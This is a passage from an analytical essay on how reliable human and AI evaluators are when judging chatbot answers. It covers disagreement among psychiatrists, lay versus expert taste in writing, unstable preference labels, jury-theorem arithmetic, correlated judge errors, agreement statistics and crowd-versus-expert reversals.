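Interviews helped explain the gap. The first psychiatrist prioritized safety and was satisfied with answers that suggested professional help and did not pose as therapy. The stricter one stressed how much users' cultures and circumstances vary, and gave high marks only to answers that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI, not a professional. The third worried most that a cold answer would make someone close the chat and not try again. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists held coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies, and that averaging their scores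 produces a standard none of them holds.

This accounts well for the ratings on the limits of AI. Whether a chatbot must keep reminding people that it is an AI is largely a policy question, which a developer could settle by writing a rule into the instructions. Other parts of the disagreement are about facts, such as whether cold answers drive people away. A psychiatrist could learn that by seeing what users did next.

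These psychiatrists had no such feedback. They also had only a few lines of text, without the tone of voice, body language and history they would have with a patient. Even those may not be enough, since Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide risk only slightly better than chance. Training can't make up for valid cues that are missing from the task. Three psychiatrists are too few to show how much the profession as a whole would disagree, but there is little reason to expect that any qualified person would have given the right rating.

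#### Where medical evaluators agree

Medical evaluators agree much more on some other tasks. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared physicians' advice about medicines with ChatGPT's. Evaluators at beginner, advanced and expert level each made 70 comparisons. All three preferred the physicians' answers at least 97% of the time, and their agreement was 0.943 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Evaluators have more to check advice about medicines against, because reference works list doses and interactions. Choosing the better of two answers is also easier than scoring a single answer on eight qualities, especially if one of the two is much better. The same evaluators agreed far less about which answers contained factual errors (0.486), so they could agree on which answer was better but disagree about what was wrong with the other. The expert found errors in 56% of the chatbot's answers, while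 the advanced evaluator found them in 33%.

Agreement between clinicians also varies within psychiatry, as we would expect if experts are skilled at some tasks in their field and not at others. In field trials of psychiatry's diagnostic manual, agreement ranged from 0.20 to 0.78, depending on the diagnosis.

A cue that is usually valid can mislead experts too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model's help. When the model was right and the physician had been wrong, the physician accepted the correction 77% of the time if a citation supported it and 34% of the time if not. Relying on citations was sensible, but it also made wrong advice more persuasive. Physicians who had been right resisted the model's wrong answer 92% of the time when it had no supporting citation,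 but only 35% of the time when it did. The exact figures are uncertain because there were few such cases, but the difference is large.

### What patients can judge

Patients are often the best judges of qualities other than correctness, such as whether they understand an answer. This matters because correct instructions about a medicine are little use to a patient who can't understand them.

Patients can also judge whether a reply treats them with respect. When Bai and colleagues asked both of their panels to rate empathy, the oncologists thought the chatbot showed more than the physicians did, while the patients thought it showed less. Since the replies were meant for people with cancer, the patients' view is probably the better guide to how such people would feel.

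People's impressions of empathy also have some basis in the text. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, a large online sample rated a chatbot's answers as more empathic than physicians' answers. The researchers analysed the wording and found more validation, more praise for seeking help and less judgemental language in the chatbot's answers. But participants also rated an answer as more empathic when they believed a physician had written it, whether or not one had. A label can therefore influence lay people even on a question they are well placed to answer.

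Patients can usually tell whether a reply addresses what they wanted to find out, but they are less able to tell whether it leaves out something medically important. Bai and colleagues defined completeness differently for their two panels. The oncologists looked for clinically significant omissions and judged 97.6% of the chatbot's replies about treatment fully complete. The patients considered whether the reply had dealt with all the questions in the message, and rated only 64.7% at least moderately complete. Both panels could be right, since a reply might cover the relevant medicine thoroughly but not address whether the person should go ahead with an operation.

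A long answer can seem complete without being correct. The systematic review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* reports that AI answers tended to be longer than physicians' answers, and that people often found them more complete and informative. The extra detail can help patients only if it is accurate.

*Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports this difference. Three patients with inflammatory bowel disease and three specialists compared ChatGPT's answers to 263 questions with answers from a handbook written mainly by doctors, without knowing which were which. Both groups found ChatGPT's answers more complete, but on accuracy the specialists favoured the handbook while the patients leaned towards ChatGPT. The groups were tiny and the version of ChatGPT dates from 2023, so the split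 over accuracy is weak evidence by itself.

The same study also suggests that people find it hard to judge these qualities separately. Across all six evaluators, the overall quality score for ChatGPT's answers correlated at 0.84 with both accuracy and empathy. Good answers may have been both more accurate and more empathic, or pleasant answers may have seemed more accurate than they were.

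## What does their feedback measure when there is no correct answer?

Questions of taste and values often have no correct answer to compare a person's verdict with. The third prediction is that people's feedback will be a valid measure of their own taste but unstable on questions they have not thought about, such as how harmful it would be for a chatbot to explain a nuclear reactor's controls.

### Lay and expert taste in writing

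In 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery compared poems by ten poets, including Shakespeare, Emily Dickinson and T.S. Eliot, with poems that ChatGPT wrote in the style of each. They used the first five poems it produced for each poet, regardless of quality. In one experiment, people rated ten of the poems, half of them human, on qualities such as beauty and originality. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reanalysed the answers of 230 readers who had no information about who wrote the poems. On average, they rated the AI poems 5.30 out of 7 and the human poems 4.18.

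Porter and Machery think readers preferred the AI poems partly because they were easier to understand, and Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT’s Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, agrees. Davis, a computer scientist, considers a real Whitman poem far better than ChatGPT's imitation, and thinks this is close to an objective truth. But Davis says someone who prefers the cheerful, shallow imitation may be perfectly reasonable. The choice of poets probably mattered too, since most did not write for a mass audience. Davis suspects Rudyard Kipling or Robert Frost would have done better.

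Unlike that experiment, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared lay readers with trained ones, using prose. The experts were 28 writers from leading US master's (MFA) programmes in creative writing. They and three AI models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. The same experts and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which.

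At first the AI models worked only from a prompt with instructions and sample passages. For 30 of the authors, the researchers also fine-tuned a model, training it further on that author's complete works.

| Question | Readers | Chose AI over human, prompt only | Chose AI over human, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is better written? | MFA | about 27% | 58% |
| Which is better written? | General | about 57% | 70% |
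| Which is closer to the author's style? | MFA | about 29% | 74% |
| Which is closer to the author's style? | General | about 51% | 80% |

The prompt-only percentages follow from the odds ratios in the study. The models date from 2024, so newer ones might do better from a prompt alone.

Whether the general readers made a mistake depends on what they were asked. Those who judged style could see a passage by the real author, so resemblance was at least partly a matter of fact. MFA readers found the human imitation closer about 71% of the time, while general readers split almost evenly, so the general readers probably missed real differences in style.

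MFA readers and general readers seem to have applied different standards when judging which passage was better written. MFA readers disliked passages that a detection program easily recognised as AI writing, and clichés explained about 16% of this effect. General readers did not mark such passages down. A phrase that is tired to someone who has read it many times may be vivid to someone new to it. Reading more might change the newer reader's mind, but that does not make their present enjoyment an error.

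The experts' verdicts are not a neutral standard either. The experts had written the human passages, although they never judged their own, and their similar training may have taught them shared conventions as well as better judgement. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) interviewed expert writers after a similar experiment and found that preferring AI passages had made some of them question their own standards for good writing.

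The MFA readers agreed with one another more than the general readers did. Based on the agreement scores that Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon report, two MFA readers would have picked the same prompt-only passage as better written about 77% of the time, and two general readers about 55%. Joke writers also seem to agree more than crowdworkers about how funny a text is. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) lists agreement of 0.40 for joke writers and 0.12 for crowdworkers, where 1 is perfect, although the two groups rated different texts.

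General readers may disagree because they have firm but different tastes, or because many of them are close to guessing. Comparing readers with one another can't distinguish between these explanations, but showing the same people the same passages a month later could.

A reader's rating may also be linked to their guess about who made the work. In Chen and colleagues' reanalysis, readers were 11.5 percentage points more likely to say a human wrote a poem for each extra point they gave it. The researchers found the same tendency in an online test where 11,123 people judged 50 pictures. People with the lowest opinion of AI art still chose an AI picture as their favourite 47% of the time, and many of them believed a human had made it. A developer who asked these people about AI art in general would get a different answer from one who showed them pictures, though both answers could be sincere.

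### What training on lay taste would reward

A standard reward model gives a text the same score regardless of who will read it. If 60 in 100 readers prefer a rhyming poem to an unrhymed one, the rhyming poem gets the higher score. A system trained hard on that score would write rhyming poems nearly every time, even though 40 in 100 readers wanted something else. Similarly, if most evaluators don't mind clichés, their labels won't discourage a system from using them.

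ChatGPT's poems in the 2024 experiment were alike. Davis set aside one that copied Chaucer and found that 42 of the other 49 used four-line stanzas, nearly all with one of two simple rhyme schemes. A rule based only on stanzas and rhymes could correctly classify about 88% of both the AI and the human poems. Readers in the experiment on authorship were right only 46.6% of the time, according to *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025). The paper also cites research that found AI poetry less varied than human poetry in rhyme and meaning.

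None of this shows that lay feedback caused the sameness. Testing that would require comparing the same model before and after training on preference labels. Chakrabarty and colleagues do show that a model can write outside its usual style, because the detection program flagged 97% of the prompt-only passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The usual style could still come from some other stage of training.

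### Answers with no opinion behind them

People may answer questions about values without holding a view. In a 1964 study, Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, often gave almost unrelated answers. Some had no opinion and answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

People can also construct a preference on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, they choose differently when told a treatment has a "90% survival rate" than when told it has a "10% mortality rate", although both mean the same thing. Their answers are sincere and reflect something they care about, but also depend on the wording.

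*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should find out which kind of answer evaluators have given before combining their labels. It places answers on a spectrum from non-attitudes, which contain no information about a person's values, through constructed preferences, which contain some, to genuine preferences, which contain the most but can still be unsettled. It treats misread instructions and similar mistakes separately, as measurement faults. The paper's four main checks all test for consistency.

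| Check | Example | What inconsistency suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Show the same reply again weeks later | The person may have no opinion |
| Wording | Ask for the same thing in different words | The person may be constructing a preference |
| Order | Swap the positions of the two replies | The person may not be reading carefully |
| Related items | Use several cases that involve the same value | The person may have no settled position |

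Evaluators can pass all four checks and still be answering different questions. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each may be perfectly consistent in their own ratings.

Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first check to PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot replies from 1 to 100. One person saw the same friendly reply to "Hello" three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could see that answer as balanced or evasive. The researchers found 44 cases in which one person's ratings of identical replies differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement faults and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

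These classifications depend on the researchers' own reading of each case. The researchers also looked only at ratings that had changed, so the 44 cases can't show how common each type is. Still, the "Hello" example fits poorly with the third prediction, since greetings are very familiar. Familiarity may not make feedback stable when people have no reason to care which reply they get.

To check whether wording affects ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues used the dataset from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated how harmful 150 requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. They picked three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent. The share of people whose two ratings differed by more than 30 points was 5.0% for the pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, 22.2% for the pair about finding weaknesses in software, and 24.2% for the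 pair about overriding a reactor's safety systems.

This only weakly supports the prediction that people are less stable on unfamiliar questions. Most people rated the Goldman Sachs questions close to zero, which left little room for disagreement. The two reactor requests were also not quite equivalent. One asked how to increase reactivity while ignoring alarms, and the other asked how to "maximize reactor power output", which sounds more like something an engineer might legitimately want.

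### What happens when inconsistent evaluators are removed

Two figures in the paper overstate the effect of filtering out inconsistent evaluators. The paper reports that filtering flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests and moved average ratings by over 13 points. If those figures were accurate, developers' safety data might depend heavily on people with no real opinion.

The 13 points are the difference between the more consistent half of the evaluators and the less consistent half. Removing one half would move the overall average by only about half that, or 6.6 points. For the verdicts, the researchers simulated panels of five people. Panels of consistent evaluators gave a different majority verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 of the 150 requests, or 11.3%. Panels of inconsistent evaluators differed on 11. The 18.6% seems to come from adding the two together.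 Still, even a change of 11.3%, about one verdict in nine, would matter to a developer.

It is less clear that the filter keeps genuine preferences. The researchers grouped requests by theme, such as self-harm, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme compared with a random selection of requests. People whose ratings varied less within themes counted as more consistent. Unlike the check on PRISM, the filter did not use repeated ratings of the same request.

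One evaluator might think a chatbot should avoid the topic of self-harm altogether and rate every request about it close to 90. Another, with equally firm views, might think it is fine to ask how to protect a relative but dangerous to ask for methods, and give ratings from 10 to 95. The first will look consistent and the second may look inconsistent, even if both would give exactly the same ratings next month. Li and colleagues deliberately included requests of varying severity, so evaluators had good reason to vary their ratings.

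The filter tended to keep people who saw more harm, because a person's inconsistency had a correlation of −0.65 with their average harm rating. Age, education, politics and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so the filter did not select an obvious demographic group. It may have removed some people who were guessing, but it probably also removed people who judged requests case by case. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown whether this kind of filtering produces a better reward model.

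### When disagreement is worth keeping

Li and colleagues think developers should learn from disagreement about harm instead of averaging it away. In their data, people who had experienced more online toxicity tended to give higher harm ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people tended to give lower ones. A majority vote hides these differences, but a developer whose chatbot serves all these people may want to know who would object to an answer as well as how many.

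The background traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, while features of the requests explained about 27%. But when Li and colleagues adapted safety models to individual evaluators, the models predicted ratings significantly better, which would be hard to explain if the disagreements were all guesswork.

Ghafouri and colleagues reply that developers must show that a person has a stable preference before building a system around it. Predicting ratings more accurately only partly meets this demand, because a model might improve by learning that one person gives high numbers to everything, which is a habit in using the scale more than a view about harm. But requiring stability can be too strict when evaluators have authority over a decision, since people normally keep their vote even when they are undecided.

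Experts can have good reasons to disagree with each other and still change their own scores over time. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make a small language model reproduce the scores that nine experts in computing gave to business proposals. They argue that the experts had different but reasonable standards. When experts scored some proposals again about three months later, 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, 37.5% rose by one point and 25% fell by one point. These percentages could come from as few as eight scores, so they are only a rough guide.

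If experts often fail to repeat their own scores, a model can't be expected to match them exactly. The best method for any single expert matched about 46% of scores. But the experts' own scores never changed by more than a point, while a model adjusted to each expert missed by two or more points 41.6% of the time. The experts' inconsistency therefore can't explain most of the model's larger errors.

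When the researchers added each expert's stated criteria to the information they used to adjust the model, the model became less accurate for seven of the nine experts. The experts wrote these criteria after scoring, so they may have described standards they had not used. Alternatively, the small model may have used the descriptions badly. The model did much better on technical validity, which it could judge mostly from the proposal, than on innovativeness, where it matched about 4% of scores.

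### How to check for a genuine preference

A test-retest check shows people the same items twice and counts how often they give the same answer. A developer might use one to find out how a chatbot should talk to someone who is grieving. An evaluator compares 20 pairs of replies, each with one comforting and one practical reply. Two weeks later, the evaluator sees the same pairs mixed in with new ones, with the order of the replies in each pair swapped.

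Someone who guessed both times would make the same choice on about 10 of the 20 pairs. Guessing would produce 17 or more matches only about once in 800 attempts, so it is a very unlikely explanation for 17 matches. We would expect 17 from someone who had a firm view on 14 pairs and guessed on the other six. Twelve matches suggests a firm view on only about four pairs, and pure guessing would produce 12 or more a quarter of the time.

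Seventeen matches out of 20 would still not prove a genuine preference about grief, because a person who always chose the longer reply would match on all 20. The developer should vary the length of the replies and reword the grieving person's message without changing its meaning. If the evaluator still chooses comfort in about 17 of 20 pairs, it is reasonable to call the preference genuine. The evidence would be stronger if the evaluator also chose comforting replies when they needed support themselves.

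The same method could test the third prediction properly. People who read a thriller every week could judge 20 pairs of thriller openings in addition to the 20 pairs about grief. Scores like 17 on thrillers and 12 on grief, across many such readers, would support the prediction.

These checks don't have to cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. At 50 cents a rating, repeating 5% of a 10,000-item project would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They also recommend offering an "unsure" option, so people without an opinion don't have to invent one.

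## Would more evaluators, or evaluators who agree, be more accurate?

Developers often try to reduce evaluators' mistakes by asking several people the same question and taking the majority verdict. They also tend to treat close agreement as a sign of quality. The fourth prediction is that adding evaluators will remove random error but not shared error. If so, a majority vote will correct only some mistakes, and evaluators who agree may all have made the same mistake.

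### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for asking more people comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who in 1785 studied groups that vote between two options, one of which is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out two assumptions: every voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, and voters are independent, so learning that one was right doesn't change the chance that another was. Under these assumptions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%.

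For an odd number $n$ of evaluators who are each right with probability $p$, the formula is:

$$P(\text{majority right}) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term gives the probability that exactly $k$ evaluators are right. If five evaluators are each right 75% of the time, the probability that exactly three are right is 0.264, exactly four 0.396, and all five 0.237. These add up to about 0.90, so the majority is right about 90% of the time.

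By the same arithmetic, adding evaluators makes the majority less accurate when each evaluator is usually wrong. Five evaluators who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 32% of the time, and 101 of them do so about 2% of the time.

### Why the fact-checkers fell short of 90%

The crowdworkers who checked Gemini's sentences for Jain and colleagues were individually right 75.1% of the time, almost the same as in the first example, but their majority was right 80.6% of the time rather than the example's 90%. The comparison is approximate because the researchers had an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence and counted every tie as a verdict of "inaccurate". Six independent evaluators would tie 13% of the time, so under this rule they would be right on only 83% of true sentences. But many sentences had an odd number of ratings, so ties probably explain only a few points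 of the gap.

Two other explanations are that some sentences were harder than others and that evaluators shared errors. The table compares them using invented numbers. In every row, evaluators are right 75% of the time on average and vote independently on any given sentence.

| Sentences | One evaluator | Majority of 5 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally hard (75% right on each) | 75% | 90% | Nearly 100% |
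| Half easy (95% right), half hard (55% right) | 75% | 80% | 92% |
| 70% easy (90% right), 30% misleading (40% right) | 75% | 79% | 71% |

A misleading sentence is one that most evaluators get wrong, perhaps because the first page in a web search repeats the false claim. Evaluators can make the same mistake without talking to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that even a secret ballot does not make votes independent in Condorcet's sense, since voters may rely on the same evidence or assumptions. As a group grows, its accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the evidence does not mislead people. In the last row that share is 70%, which is lower than one person's accuracy.

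The observed 80.6% is close to both the second and third rows, so a developer can't tell from it whether hiring more evaluators would help. Extra evaluators would make the majority more accurate if the sentences are merely hard, but less accurate if some are misleading. A developer could find out which is true by collecting many more ratings for a sample of sentences with gold labels and checking whether the majority becomes more accurate.

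*Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds*, by Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos, uses simulations and mathematical analysis to study groups that face a mix of easy and difficult questions. Moderate-sized groups were often the most accurate. The Santa Fe Institute, where Galesic works, puts the best size at around five to seven for questions such as which diagnosis fits a patient's symptoms. In the last row of the table, accuracy peaks at a group size of five.

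Real misleading questions are easy to find. *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012) gives the example of asking whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney. Koriat also had people judge which of two lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger, and deliberately included pairs that most people got wrong. Individuals were right about a quarter of the time on those pairs.

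Trusting the more confident person can reduce accuracy. Koriat paired people up and took the more confident person's answer to each question. On questions that most people got right, this raised accuracy from 82.5% for the better member of the pair to 85.9%. On misleading questions, which most people got wrong, it lowered accuracy from 26.6% to 19.9%. People were more confident in popular answers, even though they did not know what anyone else had chosen.

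### How many votes is a crowd worth?

Researchers can estimate how much information a group loses when its members make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a formula from survey statistics:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{\phi}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges count as nine independent judges if their errors are unrelated ($\bar{\phi} = 0$), but as only one if they all err on the same items ($\bar{\phi} = 1$).

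Kohli tested nine AI judges from seven companies, mostly on whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth only about 2.2 independent votes. Human errors were less correlated, at roughly 0.08 to 0.16, as implied by the finding that ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. Even correlations this small limit the benefit of adding people, because the number of independent votes a group is worth, $n_{\text{eff}}$, can never exceed $1/\bar{\phi}$, where $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation. A thousand people whose errors correlate at 0.16 are worth about six independent votes.

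The human figures are probably too favourable. Kohli's gold label was the majority verdict of 100 people, so any mistake most of them made counted as the right answer. The tasks also required only ordinary reading. People judging legal advice may share more errors, but these data can't show how many more.

### Lay crowds and the news

The most encouraging evidence for crowds comes from news. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021), 1,128 Americans on Mechanical Turk rated the accuracy of articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. Each person saw only the headline and opening lines of 20 of the 207 articles, while three professional fact-checkers researched every article. The researchers formed crowds with equal numbers of people who leaned Democratic and Republican.

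The fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another at 0.62 on average. When lay raters could see who had published an article, the average rating from eight lay raters correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.58, which was not significantly lower. With 22 lay raters, the correlation was 0.66. Each rating took about 36 seconds, and ten ratings cost roughly 90 cents.

This comparison makes the crowd look slightly better than it was, because an average of three fact-checkers contains less random error than any one of them and is therefore easier to match. If the fact-checkers' ratings were equally spread out, a correlation of 0.66 with their average corresponds to about 0.57 with a single fact-checker, slightly below the fact-checkers' correlation of 0.62 with one another. The crowd's result is still impressive, since its members did no research.

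Political balance probably helped. Democrats and Republicans may each be too willing to believe stories that suit their side, but these opposite errors partly cancel out in a mixed crowd. Balance doesn't correct errors that both sides make, such as believing a well-written headline. Few developers could offset a crowd's preference for confident answers this way, because they would need to find people who distrust confidence.

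The crowd's accuracy stopped improving at about 26 people, which supports the fourth prediction. At that size, the crowd correctly classified as true or not true 82.6% of the articles on which the fact-checkers were unanimous and 74.2% of the rest. If the remaining mistakes had been random, larger crowds would have kept removing them. One likely cause is that everyone saw the same few lines, which may not have contained the evidence they needed. Allen and colleagues also warn that individuals often misjudged headlines even when the crowd did well.

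*Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021) reached a less favourable conclusion about news that people assessed in real time, finding that ordinary users could not identify false and misleading stories as effectively as professional fact-checkers. *A Modest Ox* (CSMaP, 2021), from the same New York University research centre, compares judging news with the classic wise-crowd task of guessing an ox's weight. Nothing about the ox is designed to mislead the crowd, whereas people write false stories to be believed. AI output falls in between, because an honest mistake isn't designed to deceive anyone, but developers do train systems to produce answers that people approve of.

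Crowds also work differently when people choose what to check. On the social network X, users write and rate "Community Notes" that correct misleading posts. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports evidence that these notes can be high quality, but adds that they often rely on professional fact-checkers. Their success is therefore only partial evidence of what a crowd can do without experts.

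### What agreement measures

Developers usually measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is how often the judges agree, and $P_e$ is how often they would agree if they gave out the same mix of verdicts at random. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four AI judges agreed 84.3% of the time on whether answers to legal questions were faithful. Because they gave most answers the same verdict, chance alone would have produced 74.7% agreement. The judges therefore beat chance by 9.6 points out of a possible 25.3, a kappa of 0.38. On correctness, chance agreement was the same but the judges agreed 94.2% of the time, so kappa was 0.77.

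Kappa corrects for agreement by chance but not for shared mistakes, so judges with a high kappa can still be wrong. Judges with a low kappa are not necessarily bad either, since the professional fact-checkers in the news study scored only 0.38 when they sorted articles into categories such as "true" and "misleading".

If judges were independent, a unanimous verdict would be very strong evidence. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that a majority leading by $d$ votes is right as $1/(1 + (q/p)^d)$, where $p$ is each judge's chance of being right and $q$ the chance of being wrong. With five judges who are each right 75% of the time, a 3–2 verdict is right 75% of the time and a 5–0 verdict 99.6% of the time. In practice, unanimity can be much weaker evidence. Kohli's nine AI judges were wrong on 9.1% of the items on which they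 all agreed, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

Agreement can still be useful when people are competent at a task. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), an expert relabelled 120 items from a dataset of hate speech on TikTok without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of the items, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous.

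*How to detect high-performing individuals and groups* (Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues, 2019) shows when agreement is a good guide to accuracy. Suppose two evaluators judge independently between two options, and are right with probabilities $p$ and $q$. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$.

If the colleague is right 70% of the time, an evaluator who is right 80% of the time agrees with them on 62% of cases, and one who is right 60% of the time agrees on 54%. If the colleague is right only 40% of the time, the figures are 44% and 48%, so the better evaluator agrees less often. A developer who dismissed the evaluators who disagreed most would then dismiss the most accurate ones.

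Kurvers and colleagues confirmed with real judgements that people who agree more with others tend to be more accurate when the group is usually right. Among radiologists reading breast scans, the rank correlation between agreement and accuracy was 0.56. For skin cancer diagnoses, political forecasts and questions about which of two cities is larger, it was 0.83 or 0.84. All four groups were right more often than not on average. In the cases that most people got wrong, those who agreed more with others were no longer more accurate.

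A developer can avoid this problem by mixing in questions with gold labels and trusting evaluators according to how accurately they answer them. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) describes a similar proposal for Community Notes by Alimohammadi and others, who argue that rewarding consensus pushes raters with minority views towards the majority. They would give more weight to raters who have proved reliable.

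### Rating evaluators without gold labels

For some tasks nobody has a gold label. Shanteau and another psychologist, David Weiss, proposed a way to assess judges in these cases. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index rests on the idea that a good judge gives different ratings to different things and similar ratings to the same thing seen twice:

$$\text{CWS} = \frac{\text{discrimination}}{\text{inconsistency}}$$

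Discrimination is the variance between a judge's ratings of different items, and inconsistency is the variance between repeated ratings of the same item. The score is the ratio of the first to the second. Suppose two evaluators each rate three answers twice, from 1 to 10. One gives 9 and 8 to the first answer, 6 and 5 to the second, and 3 and 2 to the third. Under the standard calculation, this evaluator's discrimination is 18 and inconsistency is 0.5, for a score of 36. The other gives 9 and 5, then 4 and 8, then 3 and 7. This evaluator's discrimination is 2 and inconsistency is 8, for a score of 0.25. Someone who rated at random would score about 1 on average.

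*Criteria for performance evaluation* (Weiss, Brennan and colleagues, 2009) tested whether the CWS index tracks skill by applying it to tasks with known answers. When 20 students doing mental arithmetic were ranked by CWS and by accuracy, the rankings correlated at 0.46. For 12 experienced golfers putting towards a target, the correlation was 0.68. These correlations are respectable for an index that does not use the right answers or the position of the target.

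Ranking people by how close they came to the group's average did even better, with correlations of 0.70 for arithmetic and 0.89 for golf. But the participants could already do these tasks fairly well, so the average was close to the truth. The group's average would be a poor standard on a misleading task, and CWS at least does not depend on it.

A high CWS score doesn't show that a judge is right. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that someone can get a high score by responding consistently to an irrelevant feature. For example, someone who rated answers only by their length would score very high. The index is therefore better at finding careless evaluators than mistaken ones. It also requires people to judge the same items twice, and those who remember their earlier ratings will look more consistent than they are.

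### When crowdworkers and experts disagree

If lay evaluators share errors that experts don't make, the two groups should sometimes reach opposite verdicts. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, looked for this in MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six AI models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each comparison on a five-point scale. The two experts disagreed 50.1% of the time, so about half the comparisons had no expert majority without a tie-breaking rule.

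Jha therefore concentrated on the 2,885 comparisons in which the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts agreed among themselves. The two groups gave different labels in 23.6% of these cases, counting a tie as a label, and chose opposite winners in 9.2%. When Jha used all 10,461 comparisons, the share with opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the rule for breaking ties.

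MultiPref records preferences, which may depend partly on taste, and it has no gold labels to show which group was right, so 9.2% should not be read as the crowdworkers' error rate. Psychiatrists also disagreed widely about mental health answers, so expert verdicts are not a fixed standard. In a second dataset, MT-Bench, Jha compared the benchmark's creators with recruited experts and found that the two groups chose opposite winners in 8.5% of 246 similar cases, nearly the same rate even though neither group consisted of ordinary crowdworkers.

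Some of these reversals may be random. Suppose crowdworkers and experts had identical standards, and each person independently picked the better answer 80% of the time. The two crowdworkers would agree with each other, and so would the two experts, in about 46% of comparisons. In 11% of those, the two pairs would choose opposite winners. A rate of 9.2% could therefore occur without any difference between the groups. Using more evaluators per comparison would show whether the groups differ, because random reversals would become rarer and systematic ones would remain.

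#### Why the ranking stayed the same

Despite these disagreements, crowdworkers and experts ranked the six models in exactly the same order. Switching from one group to the other changed a model's win rate by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, which was less than the gap between most of the models. The exact match was also partly luck, because two neighbouring models were only 0.8 points apart and Jha estimated a 38% chance that they would swap places. The chance that at least one model would change rank was 28%.

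Rankings of more models are less stable because the models are closer together. Jha estimated that if ten models were spread evenly over the same range of win rates, changing the evaluators would alter the ranking with probability 0.86. With twenty models, a change would be almost certain. A stable ranking of six models is therefore weak evidence that the choice of evaluators doesn't matter.

It is even weaker evidence that the labels are safe for training. Suppose crowdworkers wrongly favour the longer answer in some pairs, and all six models write the longer answer about equally often. Each model gains about as many wins from this error as it loses, so the ranking barely changes. But a reward model trained on the same labels learns which properties of an answer go with winning, so it would learn to favour longer answers. Jha suggests that reward models inherit the disagreement between groups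 but did not train one to test this.

#### Which humans an AI judge agrees with

Jha tested three AI judges, two from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google. All three agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. This suggests that the two groups differ systematically, since purely random disagreement would not make the judges agree more with one group than the other.

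The evidence is not strong. The judges changed their verdict in 24% to 45% of comparisons when Jha swapped the order of the answers, and the main figures leave out those cases. Including them shrank the differences to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and for two of the judges the difference could have been due to chance. Jha guesses, but has not tested, that the models' training data came mostly from crowdworkers. If so, a developer who checks an AI judge against crowdworkers may be comparing crowd opinion with a model that learned from it.

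## What does feedback from an AI system's own users reward?

Users usually know more than crowdworkers about what an answer is for. A tenant who asks about withholding rent knows how long the boiler has been broken, what the landlord has promised and what would count as a solution. A crowdworker reading the same answers knows none of this. The tenant may also find out later what happened when they followed the advice.

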